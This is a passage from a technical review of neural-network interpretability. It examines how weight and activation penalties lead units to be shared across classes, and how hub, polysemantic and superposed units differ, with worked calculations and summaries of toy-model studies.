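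The merged unit also causes errors. When only pixel 1 is lit, it adds 1 to both classes, so they tie. Changing its outgoing weights does not help, because the unit has the same activation whichever pixel is lit. More generally, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that merging features of any size or strength never lowers either penalty, as long as the features share no inputs and no outputs.

Features that partly overlap fall between this case and Theorem 9. Let two features have incoming norms of 1, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between their incoming weights, which is 0 for separate pixels and 1 for identical weights. Suppose one merged unit replaces both, using the average of their incoming weights, scaled so that each feature's ideal input still produces an activation of 1. Its L2 penalty is 2λ/√(1 + ρ). On an image that matches the first feature perfectly, the second class receives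 1 instead of the correct ρ. At ρ = 0.9, merging lowers the penalty from 2λ to 1.45λ and causes an error of 0.1, while at ρ = 0.1 it lowers the penalty only to 1.91λ and causes an error of 0.9.

The result changes if two unrelated features feed the same classes. Let pixels 1 and 2 both count as evidence for "4" and for "9", each with a weight of 1. Two separate units have a combined L2 penalty of 2.83λ, while one merged unit has a penalty of 2λ. Under L1, the penalties are 5.66λ and 4λ. Merging causes no error here either, because pixel brightness is never negative, so applying ReLU to the sum of the two pixels gives the same result as adding two separate ReLUs.

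Weight penalties can favour a unit that responds to unrelated inputs, provided those inputs count towards the same classes in the same proportions. For example, ink at the top left of an image and ink at the bottom right might share a unit even though they belong to different strokes.

### Sharing between unrelated tasks

Nakhleh and colleagues appear to reach a different conclusion. They find that in networks that take a single number as input, neuron sharing "almost always occurs even if the tasks are unrelated", where a task is one output with its own set of target values.

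When a network has one input x, the graph of each output is a line with bends. Each unit adds a bend at the value of x where it switches on, and its outgoing weights determine how much each output's slope changes there. If all incoming weights are 1 or −1, the L2 penalty on a unit is λ times the norm of these changes in slope.

Suppose the data points are at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The first output must equal 0, 0, 1 and 3 at these points, and the second must equal 0, 0, 1 and 1. Joining each output's points with straight lines requires the following bends.

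| Position | Change in slope, output 1 | Change in slope, output 2 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | +1 | +1 | 1.41λ |
| x = 2 | +1 | −1 | 1.41λ |

Two units that each feed both outputs therefore have a total penalty of 2.83λ. The first output could also fit its points with a single bend of +2 at x = 1.5. If it were the only output, the L2 penalty would be 2λ either way. But the second output still has to bend at x = 1 and x = 2, so giving the first output a separate bend raises the total to 2λ + λ + λ = 4λ. The penalty is lowest when both outputs bend at the same places, even though one curve keeps getting steeper and the other flattens out.

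Nakhleh and colleagues prove that joining the data points with straight lines is always a solution with the lowest penalty. It is the only one unless the changes in slope at two neighbouring points have the same proportions across all the outputs, which has probability zero for random real-valued targets. This solution needs at most N − 1 units for N data points, and every unit contributes to every output. In a test with five data points, networks with one output learned a different curve from each of three random starts. After the researchers added a second output with random targets, all three starts led to the same curve for the first output.

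This is consistent with the calculation for separate pixels. With one input number, a unit can detect only whether x is above or below some threshold, so unrelated tasks can easily require the same unit. A digit classifier has 784 inputs, so two of its units can detect different things. The theorem also covers only solutions with the lowest possible penalty, and Nakhleh and colleagues list whether training converges to such solutions as an open question. It leaves the biases and a straight-line term unpenalised.

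### A simulation in which L2 shares more than L1

Shenouda and colleagues tested neuron sharing on artificial data. They drew 50 random points in two dimensions and passed them through a random network with five hidden units to get three target values for each point. They then trained three networks to reproduce the targets, one with an L2 penalty, one with an L1 penalty and one with no penalty. Each started with 150 hidden units, the most such a problem can need under their theory (50 points times three outputs). Training ran for two million steps with the Adam optimiser.

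They scaled each unit's incoming weights to a norm of 1, then counted the unit as active if the absolute values of its outgoing weights summed to more than 0.001.

| Penalty | Active units out of 150 | Sharing between outputs |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 5 | Strong |
| L1 | 85 | Little |
| None | 130 | Not reported |

The L2 network ended up with five units, the same number as the network that generated the data, and these units fed all three outputs. The theory of L2 favours this outcome but does not guarantee it, because a network with copies of the five units would have had the same penalty.

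The L1 result is harder to explain. According to the derivation, L1 on both layers should encourage sharing as much as L2 does and should also remove copies. The simulation also conflicts with the digit experiments, in which Dixit and colleagues found stronger concentration under L1 than under L2.

The two studies agree that either penalty leaves fewer working units than no penalty. In the digit networks, the index of distributed computation was lower under both L1 and L2 than without regularisation at every width tested. The studies disagree about which penalty has the larger effect, and no experiment has established any of the several possible explanations for this disagreement.

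### Penalty strength and the optimiser

Shenouda and colleagues used λ = 10⁻⁶ for L2 and 10⁻⁹ for L1, in each case the largest strength at which the network still fitted all the data points. At these settings, L2 pulls every weight larger than 0.001 toward zero harder than L1 does, and a weight of 1 a thousand times harder. The L1 network may simply have been closer to having no penalty. In the digit networks, where the strengths are unknown, L1 could have been far stronger relative to L2.

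If training had reached the exact minimum, a weak penalty would have been enough, because it would still favour the network with the smallest penalty among those that fit the data. But training stops well short of the minimum. At the simulation's learning rate of 0.002, over two million steps of plain gradient descent, the L1 penalty would remove only 0.000004 from a weight, and the L2 penalty would shrink it by only 0.4 per cent.

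The drop to five units must therefore depend a lot on how Adam enlarges small slopes. To avoid dividing by zero, Adam adds a small constant, commonly 10⁻⁸, to the recent slope size it divides by. An L1 slope of 10⁻⁹ is well below that constant, so Adam would enlarge it less than the L2 slope on a weight of 0.1, which is 10⁻⁷. Small fluctuations in the slope of the error could also outweigh it. Shenouda and colleagues do not report the constant they used, so this remains a conjecture.

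In Nakhleh and Nowak's experiments, the choice of optimiser affected how many units stayed active. They trained networks with 80 hidden units on six data points that three units can fit exactly. One method combined the penalty Σ|wₖvₖ|, which in theory has the same solutions as L2, with a proximal step that sets small weights exactly to zero. The resulting network had only one unnecessary unit. Another network, trained at the same λ of 0.003 with AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights separately from its main update, kept many more units active throughout training. Only training with a p = 0.4 penalty reached the three-unit solution.

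But AdamW probably does not explain the L2 result of Shenouda and colleagues. At their settings, it would have shrunk the weights by the same 0.4 per cent as plain gradient descent, far too little to remove 145 units. They more likely added the L2 penalty to the loss, in which case Adam would have rescaled the penalty's gradient along with the error's.

### Penalised layers and the definition of an active unit

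The choice of penalised weights could produce the same pattern. An L1 penalty on only the outgoing layer would not favour sharing units, and the L1 network in the simulation showed little sharing. Shenouda and colleagues do not specify which weights their L1 penalty covered. Dixit and colleagues describe theirs only as a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which suggests but does not confirm that it covered both layers.

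The studies also measured different things. Shenouda and colleagues counted units with outgoing weights above a small threshold, whereas Dixit and colleagues measured contributions to accuracy. L1 training leaves many tiny weights, and a unit with outgoing weights totalling 0.002 would count as active in the simulation. In a digit classifier, a unit that small would probably never change an answer, so its contribution to accuracy would be zero. The 85 active units might therefore include only a few that produce most of the output.

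The tasks make this difference larger. The simulated networks had to match 150 target numbers exactly, so even a very small unit could help remove the last of the error, whereas a digit classifier only has to give the correct class the highest score. Shenouda and colleagues have published their code, so one could test this explanation by ablating the 85 units and measuring how much the error rises.

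## How hub, polysemantic and superposed units differ

The theory of weight penalties explains why several outputs might use the same unit, but not what makes that unit fire. The unit could respond to one stroke or to several unrelated strokes. In the second case it is polysemantic, which is usually explained by superposition. Being a hub does not imply that a unit is polysemantic or that superposition is present.

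### Effects, responses and storage

A hub is a unit whose contribution is large and spread over many classes. This definition depends only on the unit's effect on the outputs, so researchers can find hubs by switching units off, without knowing which images activate them.

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features. Whether a unit is polysemantic depends only on which inputs activate it, so a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero can still be polysemantic, even though it affects no class.

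Superposition describes how a whole layer stores features. In the usual model, the layer's activations form the vector

h = Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ,

where fᵢ is the value of feature i on a given input and wᵢ is the feature's direction, a list with one entry per unit. Elhage and colleagues speak of superposition when there are more features than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles and some must overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, also require that a decoder of a stated kind can recover each feature's value from h to within a stated error. Without such a requirement, one could assign directions to any number of properties and call every layer superposed.

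Strictly speaking, superposition is a property of a layer rather than of individual units. A unit takes part in it by having nonzero entries in several overlapping directions.

Superposition implies that some units respond to more than one feature. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) derives this from the pigeonhole principle, since features that outnumber the units cannot each have their own unit. Units can also respond to more than one feature without superposition, as several examples below show. The pigeonhole principle does not determine how strongly a unit affects the classes.

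### The four combinations

A unit can be a hub, polysemantic, both or neither.

| | Hub | Not a hub |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | Detector for a curve at the lower right, used by 0, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 | Detector for the lower loop of a 6 |
| Unrelated features | Strong unit that fires for several unrelated strokes and affects most digits | Weak unit that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars |

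The curve detector serves six of the ten digits, so it meets the cut-off proposed earlier of more than half the classes. A vertical-stroke detector that served only 1, 4, 7 and 9 would not meet it. The neuron for cats and cars is a real neuron in Inception v1, an early photograph classifier, and Anthropic (2023) gives it as an example of polysemanticity. Its weak effect in the table is an assumption.

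A hub unit and a polysemantic unit can have identical columns in a contribution map. Suppose the hub unit fires on a stroke that six classes share, and the polysemantic unit fires on either of two unrelated strokes, one found in the first three classes and the other in the last three. If both units have an activation of 1 on every image of the six classes and the same outgoing weights, switching off either has the same effect. Only changing the images, for instance by erasing a stroke, would distinguish them.

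### From many classes to many features

A vertical strip in a map indicates that a unit serves many classes. Even if those classes are unrelated, this does not establish that the unit is polysemantic. That conclusion also requires the assumption that a unit can serve unrelated classes only by responding to a different feature for each.

The map does not always even show that the unit serves many classes in the intended sense. The suppressor described earlier has large entries for nine digits but changes the score of only one. With mean replacement, a detector for a single feature can have an entry for every digit. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 on the digits with a closed loop (0, 6, 8 and 9) and 0 on the others. The unit adds its activation to the scores of the looped digits and subtracts it from the rest. If all digits are equally common, its mean activation is 0.4, so mean replacement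 changes its activation on every digit.

Replacing the unit's activation with its mean reduces the lead of 8 over 7 by 1.2 points on an image of an 8, and the lead of 7 over 8 by 0.8 points on an image of a 7. If the leads are small enough, accuracy falls on both digits, and the same applies to the other eight. The unit helps classify all ten digits using one feature, because the absence of a loop is also evidence.

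The second premise mistakenly relies on labels, when the argument depends on whether the images of the classes share something a unit could detect. Images of different digits often do, because a few kinds of stroke make up all ten digits. The written digits 4 and 7, for example, both contain a long downstroke, although the numbers have no special relation. The argument is more convincing for a unit that strongly supports both "zebra" and "teapot", because a useful shared feature is harder to find in those images.

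Whether a unit responds to one feature or several also depends on how one describes the features. A unit that fires on any ink in the right half of the image responds to one feature if that feature is "ink on the right", but to many if curves, stems and bars are counted separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about neurons in language models. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, because "do it yourself" does not contain "iy", but its training history shows the connection.

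Elhage and colleagues suggest a more objective test. Their preferred working definition of a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Classifying a unit therefore requires looking at larger networks. Cammarata reports that a small network has a single neuron for cars, while a larger one has neurons for many specific kinds of car. By the working definition, the small network's neuron covers several features, though they are related.

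A neuron that responds to varied inputs doesn't necessarily have varied effects either. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

### When the shared feature is a word

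A neuron in a language model that fires for "bank" meaning a lender and "bank" meaning a riverside may just be responding to the word. Standard measures count the two meanings as unrelated concepts and attribute the overlap to superposition. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested how often neurons respond to the shared word, using 407 words with at least two clearly different meanings. They compared neuron activations between pairs of sentences that contained either the same word or different words, with either the same meaning or different meanings.

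In all nine models tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, a shared word produced more overlap than a shared meaning. In the largest model, the average similarity of the activations was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa divide this gap by the difference in overlap between pairs that share both word and meaning and pairs that share neither. In GPT-2 the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word itself mattered less as the model resolved the meaning.

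Among neurons that a standard measure flagged as polysemantic, about 57 per cent of the activating pairs of inputs shared a word form. This figure applies only to words with several meanings, and Ait Hou and Hwa warn against reading it as the overall error of such measures. Correcting the measure for word forms reclassified 6.5 per cent of the flagged neurons in one middle layer of GPT-2 and an average of 10.4 per cent across all layers. They consider both figures lower bounds, because the correction covered only the 50 clearest word detectors for each word, but they do not deny that superposition exists.

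One of Ait Hou and Hwa's examples fits their explanation poorly. It is a feature from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many learned features, few of them active at once. The feature failed to separate the meanings of 232 words and fired on 47.5 per cent of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa say that it encodes word form, but a feature that fires for so many words cannot identify any one of them. It may respond to something much more general.

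A shared stroke could play the same role in digits as a shared word does in sentences. A test could compare two different digits that share a stroke, such as 4 and 9, with two versions of one digit that differ in shape, such as a 7 with and without a crossbar. If the first pair produced more overlap, shared strokes would explain more of the overlap than shared class. There appears to be no such published test on the hub networks.

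### More features than dimensions

The standard demonstration of superposition comes from Elhage and colleagues (2022), who trained small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer hidden dimensions and then reconstruct it. Each feature was either absent, with a value of 0, or present, with a random value between 0 and 1. The reconstruction error weighted some features more heavily than others.

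With five features and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on how often the features were present. When all five were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

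Two equally important features, x₁ and x₂, sharing one dimension show why rarity matters. The network can store the difference h = x₁ − x₂ and reconstruct the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is absent, the reconstruction is perfect. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.5, h is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so each is off by 0.5. The network could instead store only x₁ and always guess the average value of x₂.

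If each feature is present independently with probability p, the expected squared error is p²/3 for sharing and p/3 − p²/4 for the alternative.

| Each feature is present in | Error when the features share the dimension | Error when only one is stored |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of inputs | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 57% of inputs | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 10% of inputs | 0.0033 | 0.031 |
| 1% of inputs | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |

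Sharing causes errors only when both features are present, which becomes very rare as p falls. When p is below about 57 per cent, sharing gives the smaller error.

The final nonlinear step is essential. Shi and colleagues show that as two features sharing one dimension become rarer, a decoder with ReLU recovers them almost perfectly, whereas every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. In the digit classifiers, the class scores are a linear function of the hidden units, and the only later nonlinear step is choosing the highest score. The correct class can still score highest despite some interference, as in the earlier example where two units correctly handled four pixels and four classes.

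The hidden values in this toy model can be negative, unlike ReLU activations. A ReLU layer needs one unit for each sign of x₁ − x₂, which is as many units as it would need to give each feature its own. Storing features in opposite pairs therefore would not save units in the digit classifiers, although other arrangements might. Elhage and colleagues found that a small network with ReLU units could calculate the absolute values of more inputs than it could without superposition.

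### How features compete for dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned the idea into an account of how a network divides its room between features. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes feature i itself. This is the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. Each member of an opposite pair has 1/2, and each of the five features in the pentagon has 2/5. The capacities of all the features cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions.

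A well-trained network should allocate capacity where it reduces the error most. In the optimal solution, a little more capacity would reduce the error equally for every feature that shares a dimension. A feature gets its own dimension if more capacity would reduce the error by more than this even when the feature already has a full dimension. It gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the error by less.

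Scherlis and colleagues worked out the amounts for a network whose units square their inputs. Each feature has an importance v and, after scaling to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, an average fourth power k, which is large for rare features. If k is above 3,

C = (k − 1)v / ((k − 3)t) − 2/(k − 3),

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. The threshold t rises or falls until the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. For a feature that is simply present or absent, and present in about 15 per cent of inputs, k is about 5 and C = 2v/t − 1. Such a feature gets a full dimension if v exceeds t, half a dimension if v is 0.75t and nothing if v is below 0.5t.

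If k is 3 or less, sharing a dimension never helps in this model. A feature that is either present or absent has k above 3 only when it is present in less than about 21 per cent of inputs, or in more than about 79 per cent. The lower-right curve in the table of examples occurs in six of the ten digits, so its k is about 1.2 and it should get a whole dimension or none. At 60 per cent, it is also slightly too common to share a dimension in the two-feature calculation above.

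Superposition is therefore unlikely to explain a hub that serves many classes through one common stroke. It is more likely to explain how a network represents rare details, such as the crossbar on some 7s. However, these results come from toy models, and the model that Scherlis and colleagues studied has a single output, so it cannot contain hubs.

### Newer doubts about superposition

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still gives the standard account that polysemantic neurons are a natural consequence of superposition. Other researchers have begun to doubt that superposition explains the examples that made it famous.

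In one of these examples, which Cammarata worked on in 2019, a feature for cars in Inception v1 seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs, as if it were stored there for later neurons to recover. According to Cammarata, no later neuron recovers it. That removes the reason for thinking that the network uses this storage. It would not rule out superposition as Shi and colleagues define it, which requires only that some decoder could read the feature back.

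Cammarata also retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training images the same. At least 99 per cent of the neurons in the new version's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original's. Both versions presumably needed the same number of features to represent the images, so a lack of neurons cannot be the only reason the original was hard to interpret. "Easy to interpret" is a matter of judgement, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

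### Polysemantic units without superposition

Rotation is the simplest way for units to be polysemantic without superposition. Take two features in a layer of two units, with directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The directions are at right angles and each feature has a capacity of 1, so there is no superposition, but both units respond to both features. This is why Shi and colleagues define superposition by directions instead of by neurons. Rotation is most likely in layers without an activation function. Applying ReLU to each unit separately encourages features to line up with units, though Elhage and colleagues note that they often still don't.

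*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes several other ways a unit can become polysemantic. If two features usually occur together, one unit may represent both. Training may also stop at a good but imperfect solution that happens to mix features. When features are rare, they seldom occur together, so training does little to correct the network for mixing them.

A computation can also require mixed units. To multiply two numbers x and y, a network can use

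xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

and approximate the two squares with ReLU units. Some units then respond to x + y, so they fire when either x or y is large. A researcher who varied one input at a time would see a unit that responds to two independent things. The example uses four units for two inputs, so there is no shortage of room. One could also call x + y the true feature, in which case the unit is monosemantic after all.

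The network might not store features as directions. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, learned a single vector that changed a language model's behaviour on four tasks, depending on how strongly it was added to the activations. If one direction can have four meanings at four strengths, comparing the number of directions with the number of dimensions does not show how many features there are. A network could even memorise its training examples in a dense code with no meaningful features.

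Two other causes of polysemanticity are relevant to regularised digit classifiers, and neither requires a shortage of units. Features can end up in the same unit by chance at the start of training, and a weight penalty can favour merging unrelated features that support the same classes in the same proportions. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* still says that superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity seen in practice, and it gives no confirmed case of the alternatives in a real model.

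### Whether a layer with idle units can be short of room

Most units in the penalised digit classifiers are idle, which might seem to rule out superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, states the principle that a network with enough spare capacity does not need compression, and therefore does not need superposition. A layer with 195 of its 200 units idle could apparently use a separate unit for every stroke.

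But a weight penalty can make units scarce even when many are idle, because using another unit increases the penalty. A feature gets its own unit only if that reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. If only five of 200 units meet this condition, the class scores depend on those five activations, and the other 195 units have no effect.

Part of the disagreement is about which units to count. Shi and colleagues measure superposition by the number of features a decoder can recover per dimension. If a decoder could recover eight strokes from the five working units, that would be 0.04 features per unit in the whole layer but 1.6 per working unit. The second figure is the relevant one for explaining why the working units are mixed.

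A network can have fewer working units than classes without representing more features than it has units. Five units that each detect whether one stroke is present can distinguish 32 patterns, more than enough for ten digits. Each stroke would probably appear in several digits, so some units could be hubs, but all would be monosemantic.

A shortage of units also need not lead to mixing. In the toy models the number of dimensions is fixed, so an extra feature must either share dimensions with others or go unrepresented. A penalised layer can always activate another unit if the feature lowers the task loss by more than it raises the penalty. Under either L1 or L2, putting features with no inputs or outputs in common into one unit does not reduce the penalty. The penalty then depends more on the number of features than on the number of units, and dropping the least useful features can reduce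 it more than overlapping them.

Having few neurons may also lead a network to learn more general features. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, neurons in Cammarata's smaller networks covered broader categories, such as cars in general, rather than combining unrelated things. The equivalent in a digit classifier would be a detector for any curve on the right, which would serve more digits than a detector for one exact curve. But those networks were small by design and had not lost their units to a penalty.

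Training dynamics strengthen the case for a real shortage of units. L1 can shut a unit down before it has learned anything useful, and the unit is then unlikely to recover. A feature learned later may have to use one of the surviving units, even if giving it its own unit would have lowered the total loss, including the L1 penalty. There seems to be no direct evidence on how often this happens.

### Experiments that could settle the question

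Researchers could test for superposition using artificial images built from a known list of strokes, which would avoid arguments about what counts as a feature. They could train classifiers on these images with different penalties, use ablation to find the units each classifier relies on, and test how many strokes a decoder can recover from those units alone. If the decoder recovered more strokes than there were such units, the layer would be in superposition even though its other units were idle. Otherwise, any units that respond to several strokes would need another explanation.

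A second experiment could test whether units become mixed because few are available or because of the L1 penalty itself. If L1 leaves a 200-unit network with five working units, one could compare it with an unpenalised network that had only five units from the start and reached the same accuracy. Equally mixed units in both networks would suggest that the shortage causes the mixing, while mixed units in only the penalised network would suggest that the penalty does.

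Changing how often the strokes occur would also help distinguish superposition from the merging of features that support the same classes. Mixing due to superposition should increase as strokes become rarer, because they appear together, and so interfere, less often. Merging features that support the same classes causes no error even when both are present, so it should depend much less on rarity.

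One could test whether units die too early by training without a penalty until the network has learned the strokes, and only then adding L1. If the network ended up with as many working units as one penalised from the start, but fewer mixed ones, the early death of units would probably be the cause of the mixing.

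## Whether penalties on activations separate features or mix them

Researchers who want each unit to respond to a single feature often penalise activations instead of weights, since a unit that seldom fires ought to be more selective. In experiments, some networks trained with such penalties ended up with nearly one unit per feature, but in others, unrelated features shared a unit even though idle units were available.

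### What an activation penalty measures

An L1 penalty on weights depends only on the weights. An L1 penalty on activations also depends on the data. It equals

λ × the average over all inputs of Σₖ |hₖ|,

where hₖ is the activation of unit k. A unit that fires at strength 1 on every image adds λ to the training objective, while one that fires at the same strength on 1 per cent of the images adds 0.01λ.

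When a unit fires, the activation penalty changes each incoming weight in proportion to the brightness of its pixel. Unlike a weight penalty, it therefore leaves the weights from blank pixels unchanged. It doesn't act on the unit's outgoing weights, so shrinking the incoming weights and enlarging the outgoing ones to compensate lowers the penalty without changing the network's outputs. The penalty therefore has a lasting effect only if the outgoing weights are limited in some way.

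The curve detector that served six of the ten digits illustrates how this affects sharing. Suppose all digits are equally common, every activation is 0 or 1, and the outgoing weights are fixed.

| How the network detects the curve | L1 penalty on activations |
|---|---|
| One unit shared by six classes | 0.6λ |
| Six identical units, one for each class | 3.6λ |
| Six units, each firing only on its own digit | 0.6λ |

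Sharing lowers the penalty compared with six identical units, but not compared with six specialists. Likewise, if two unrelated features never appear in the same image, one unit that fires for both adds the same amount to the penalty as two separate units. Since merging the features doesn't change the penalty, whether they merge depends on the error and on how training unfolds.

### Mixing by chance in a tied autoencoder

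In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues show that unrelated features can end up in the same unit even when there are enough units for all of them. They call this incidental polysemanticity and add it to the usual explanation, that features outnumber units. The mathematics appears in an earlier post, *Incidental polysemanticity* (2023).

The post studies an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. It has n features and m hidden units, with m at least as large as n. Each training input contains exactly one feature, with a value of 1. The autoencoder is tied, meaning that the same weight Wᵢₖ connects feature i to hidden unit k and unit k back to feature i in the output. It has no biases and applies a ReLU only at the output, so hidden activations can be negative.

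In this model, the activation of unit k is Wᵢₖ when feature i is present, so an L1 penalty on the activations is also an L1 penalty on the weights. The experiment therefore cannot separate their effects, and its result applies equally to both.

Let Wᵢ be the list of feature i's weights to all the units. The network reproduces feature i correctly if the squares of these weights add up to 1 and if Wᵢ·Wⱼ is zero or negative for every other feature j. Leaving out interference between features and a constant factor, each nonzero weight changes at the rate

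(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖₂²)|Wᵢₖ| − λ.

The first term is the feature benefit. It makes a weight grow in proportion to its size for as long as the feature's output is too small. The second is the constant pull of the L1 penalty. Weights larger than

θ = λ / (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖₂²)

grow, and smaller ones shrink to zero.

The threshold θ rises during training. The length of Wᵢ soon settles close to 1, where the two forces roughly balance, and θ is then about 1 divided by the sum of the absolute weights. This makes θ about 0.1 when 100 weights of about 0.1 each remain, and about 0.5 when four weights of about 0.5 each remain. Because θ stays close to the typical size of the remaining weights, some of them are always below it until only one is left.

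The strength of the penalty mainly determines how long this takes. In the post's derivation, the number of remaining weights falls roughly as 1/(λt)², where t is approximately the number of training steps. Its simulation used a feature with 100,000 weights and λ = 0.00001. If the unknown constants in the formula are 1, about 10,000 weights should remain after 1,000 steps, 100 after 10,000 steps and one after 100,000.

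### How many units end up mixed

The winner is usually the unit that had the largest starting weight from the feature. Since the starting weights are random, two features can have the same winner.

The outcome depends on the signs of the two weights. If the signs match, each feature activates the other's output. This interference shrinks both weights, and the unit stops representing one or both features. If the signs are opposite, there is no such pressure to separate the features. For example, if "dog" gives a unit an activation of 1 and "aeroplane" gives it −1, the output ReLU can separate them perfectly. It did this for the opposite pairs in Elhage and colleagues' networks, which had too few dimensions to store every feature separately.

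There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. A given pair has the same winning unit with probability 1/m, and opposite signs with probability 1/2. The expected number of harmless collisions is therefore

n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/(4m),

which is the formula in *Incidental polysemanticity*.

This formula also gives the approximate number of mixed units, even though it counts pairs of features and several pairs could involve the same unit. Each unit has two places, one positive and one negative, and when two features collide in one place, one of them has to move. If the n features end up in random places among the 2m available, with at most one in each, the expected number of units with both places filled is n(n − 1)/(2(2m − 1)), which is again about n²/(4m).

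For 100 features, the results are as follows.

| Units | Expected mixed units | Share of all units |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.0025% |

With 100 units, about 25 hold two features, 50 hold one and 25 hold none. The expected number of units holding two features falls below one only with more than 2,500 units, or 25 for every feature.

The post reports a test of the formula on autoencoders with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 units. The formula predicts 64 mixed units in the narrowest autoencoder and four in the widest. The measured counts followed this trend, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate.

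Lecomte and colleagues report that neural noise, meaning random disturbances of the activations, can also cause incidental polysemanticity. To see how noise could replace the penalty, suppose it randomly adds 0.5 to each activation or subtracts 0.5 from it. A feature with a single weight of 1 is disturbed by exactly 0.5 in either direction. For a feature with a weight of 0.1 to each of 100 units, the total disturbance has a roughly bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and exceeds 0.5 about 16 per cent of the time. If the feature is absent and its output before the ReLU would otherwise be −0.5, only the spread-out version can produce a false positive. Noise of this kind therefore favours using one unit per feature, after which the same collisions can occur. Bell-shaped noise with a fixed standard deviation would not, because the total disturbance would have the same distribution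 in both versions.

### The objection about features that never appear together

A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the training data never contain two features at once. If "dog" and "aeroplane" appear together, their activations of 1 and −1 cancel in the neuron they share, and the network reproduces neither. The commenter expected much less mixing if features appeared independently, and probably none if they were also common enough and the network trained for long enough.

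The reply agreed that the result depends on this assumption but defended it as fairly realistic, because most unrelated features rarely appear together. It also accepted that an experiment should vary how often features co-occur, but the post does not include such an experiment.

Suppose two features already share a unit, and each is independently present in 1 per cent of inputs. Both are present in one input out of 10,000, where the squared error is 2, so sharing adds only 0.0002 to the average error.

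To move to an idle unit, "aeroplane" must first develop a small weight ε to it. If its weight vector keeps a length of 1, this lowers the average error by 2 × 0.0001 × ε² and raises the penalty by nearly 0.01λε. When ε is small, the rise in the penalty is larger because ε² is much smaller than ε. With λ = 0.01, the new weight has to reach about 0.4 before the move lowers the objective, and gradient descent will not take it there. Without the penalty, even a tiny new weight would lower the objective.

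The L1 penalty can therefore preserve a collision even after the features start to appear together. The commenter's prediction could still be right, because in the proposed experiment the features would appear together from the start, while each still had weights to many units. The error could then prevent some collisions from forming.

### Why the penalty makes individual units matter

The commenter also asked why the model needed a penalty at all, since without one every unit would probably respond to many features. According to the reply, this is right, but individual units would then have no special role.

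Rotating all the weight vectors together does not change the network's outputs, because they depend only on the dot products Wᵢ·Wⱼ. The rotation does not change an L2 penalty either, but it can change an L1 penalty. With two features and two units, the L1 penalty is λ per feature when each feature has its own unit and 1.41λ when a 45-degree rotation spreads both features over both units, so it favours giving each feature its own unit.

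In this model, the penalty separates most features that would otherwise be spread across all the units. Some remain mixed by chance, but there is no more mixing overall than in training without the penalty.

### Penalties and biases that produce selective units

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, got much closer to one feature per unit. Their data had 512 features, each present in one input out of 64, so an input contained eight features on average. A fixed random projection compressed these features into 64 numbers, and the network had to recover the original values. In the main experiments, the network had 1,024 hidden ReLU units, twice the number of features.

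Each unit's score was its strongest activation divided by the sum of its activations for all 512 features, which were presented one at a time. A unit with an activation of 0.9 for one feature, 0.1 for another and 0 for the rest scores 0.9. Units that scored above 0.999 were classed as monosemantic.

A stronger L1 penalty on activations produced more monosemantic units, but too strong a penalty increased the task loss. Jermyn and colleagues trained a network without the penalty, starting its units with negative biases instead. It was about as monosemantic as the best network trained with L1, and its loss was comparable or lower.

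A negative bias stops weak inputs from activating a unit. Suppose a unit has a bias of −0.3 and receives 1 from its main feature and 0.2 from each of several others. When features are presented one at a time, the main feature gives an activation of 0.7 and each of the others gives zero, so the unit gets a perfect selectivity score. But two of the others add up to 0.4, which is enough to activate the unit without its main feature. Testing one feature at a time can therefore make a unit look more selective than it is on the training data, where eight features typically appear together.

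The biases started at about −1, so at first no unit fired and the network could not learn. Weight decay applied only to the biases slowly moved them toward zero until the units began to fire. Jermyn and colleagues turned this decay off for the second half of training so that the biases could settle where the task loss was lowest.

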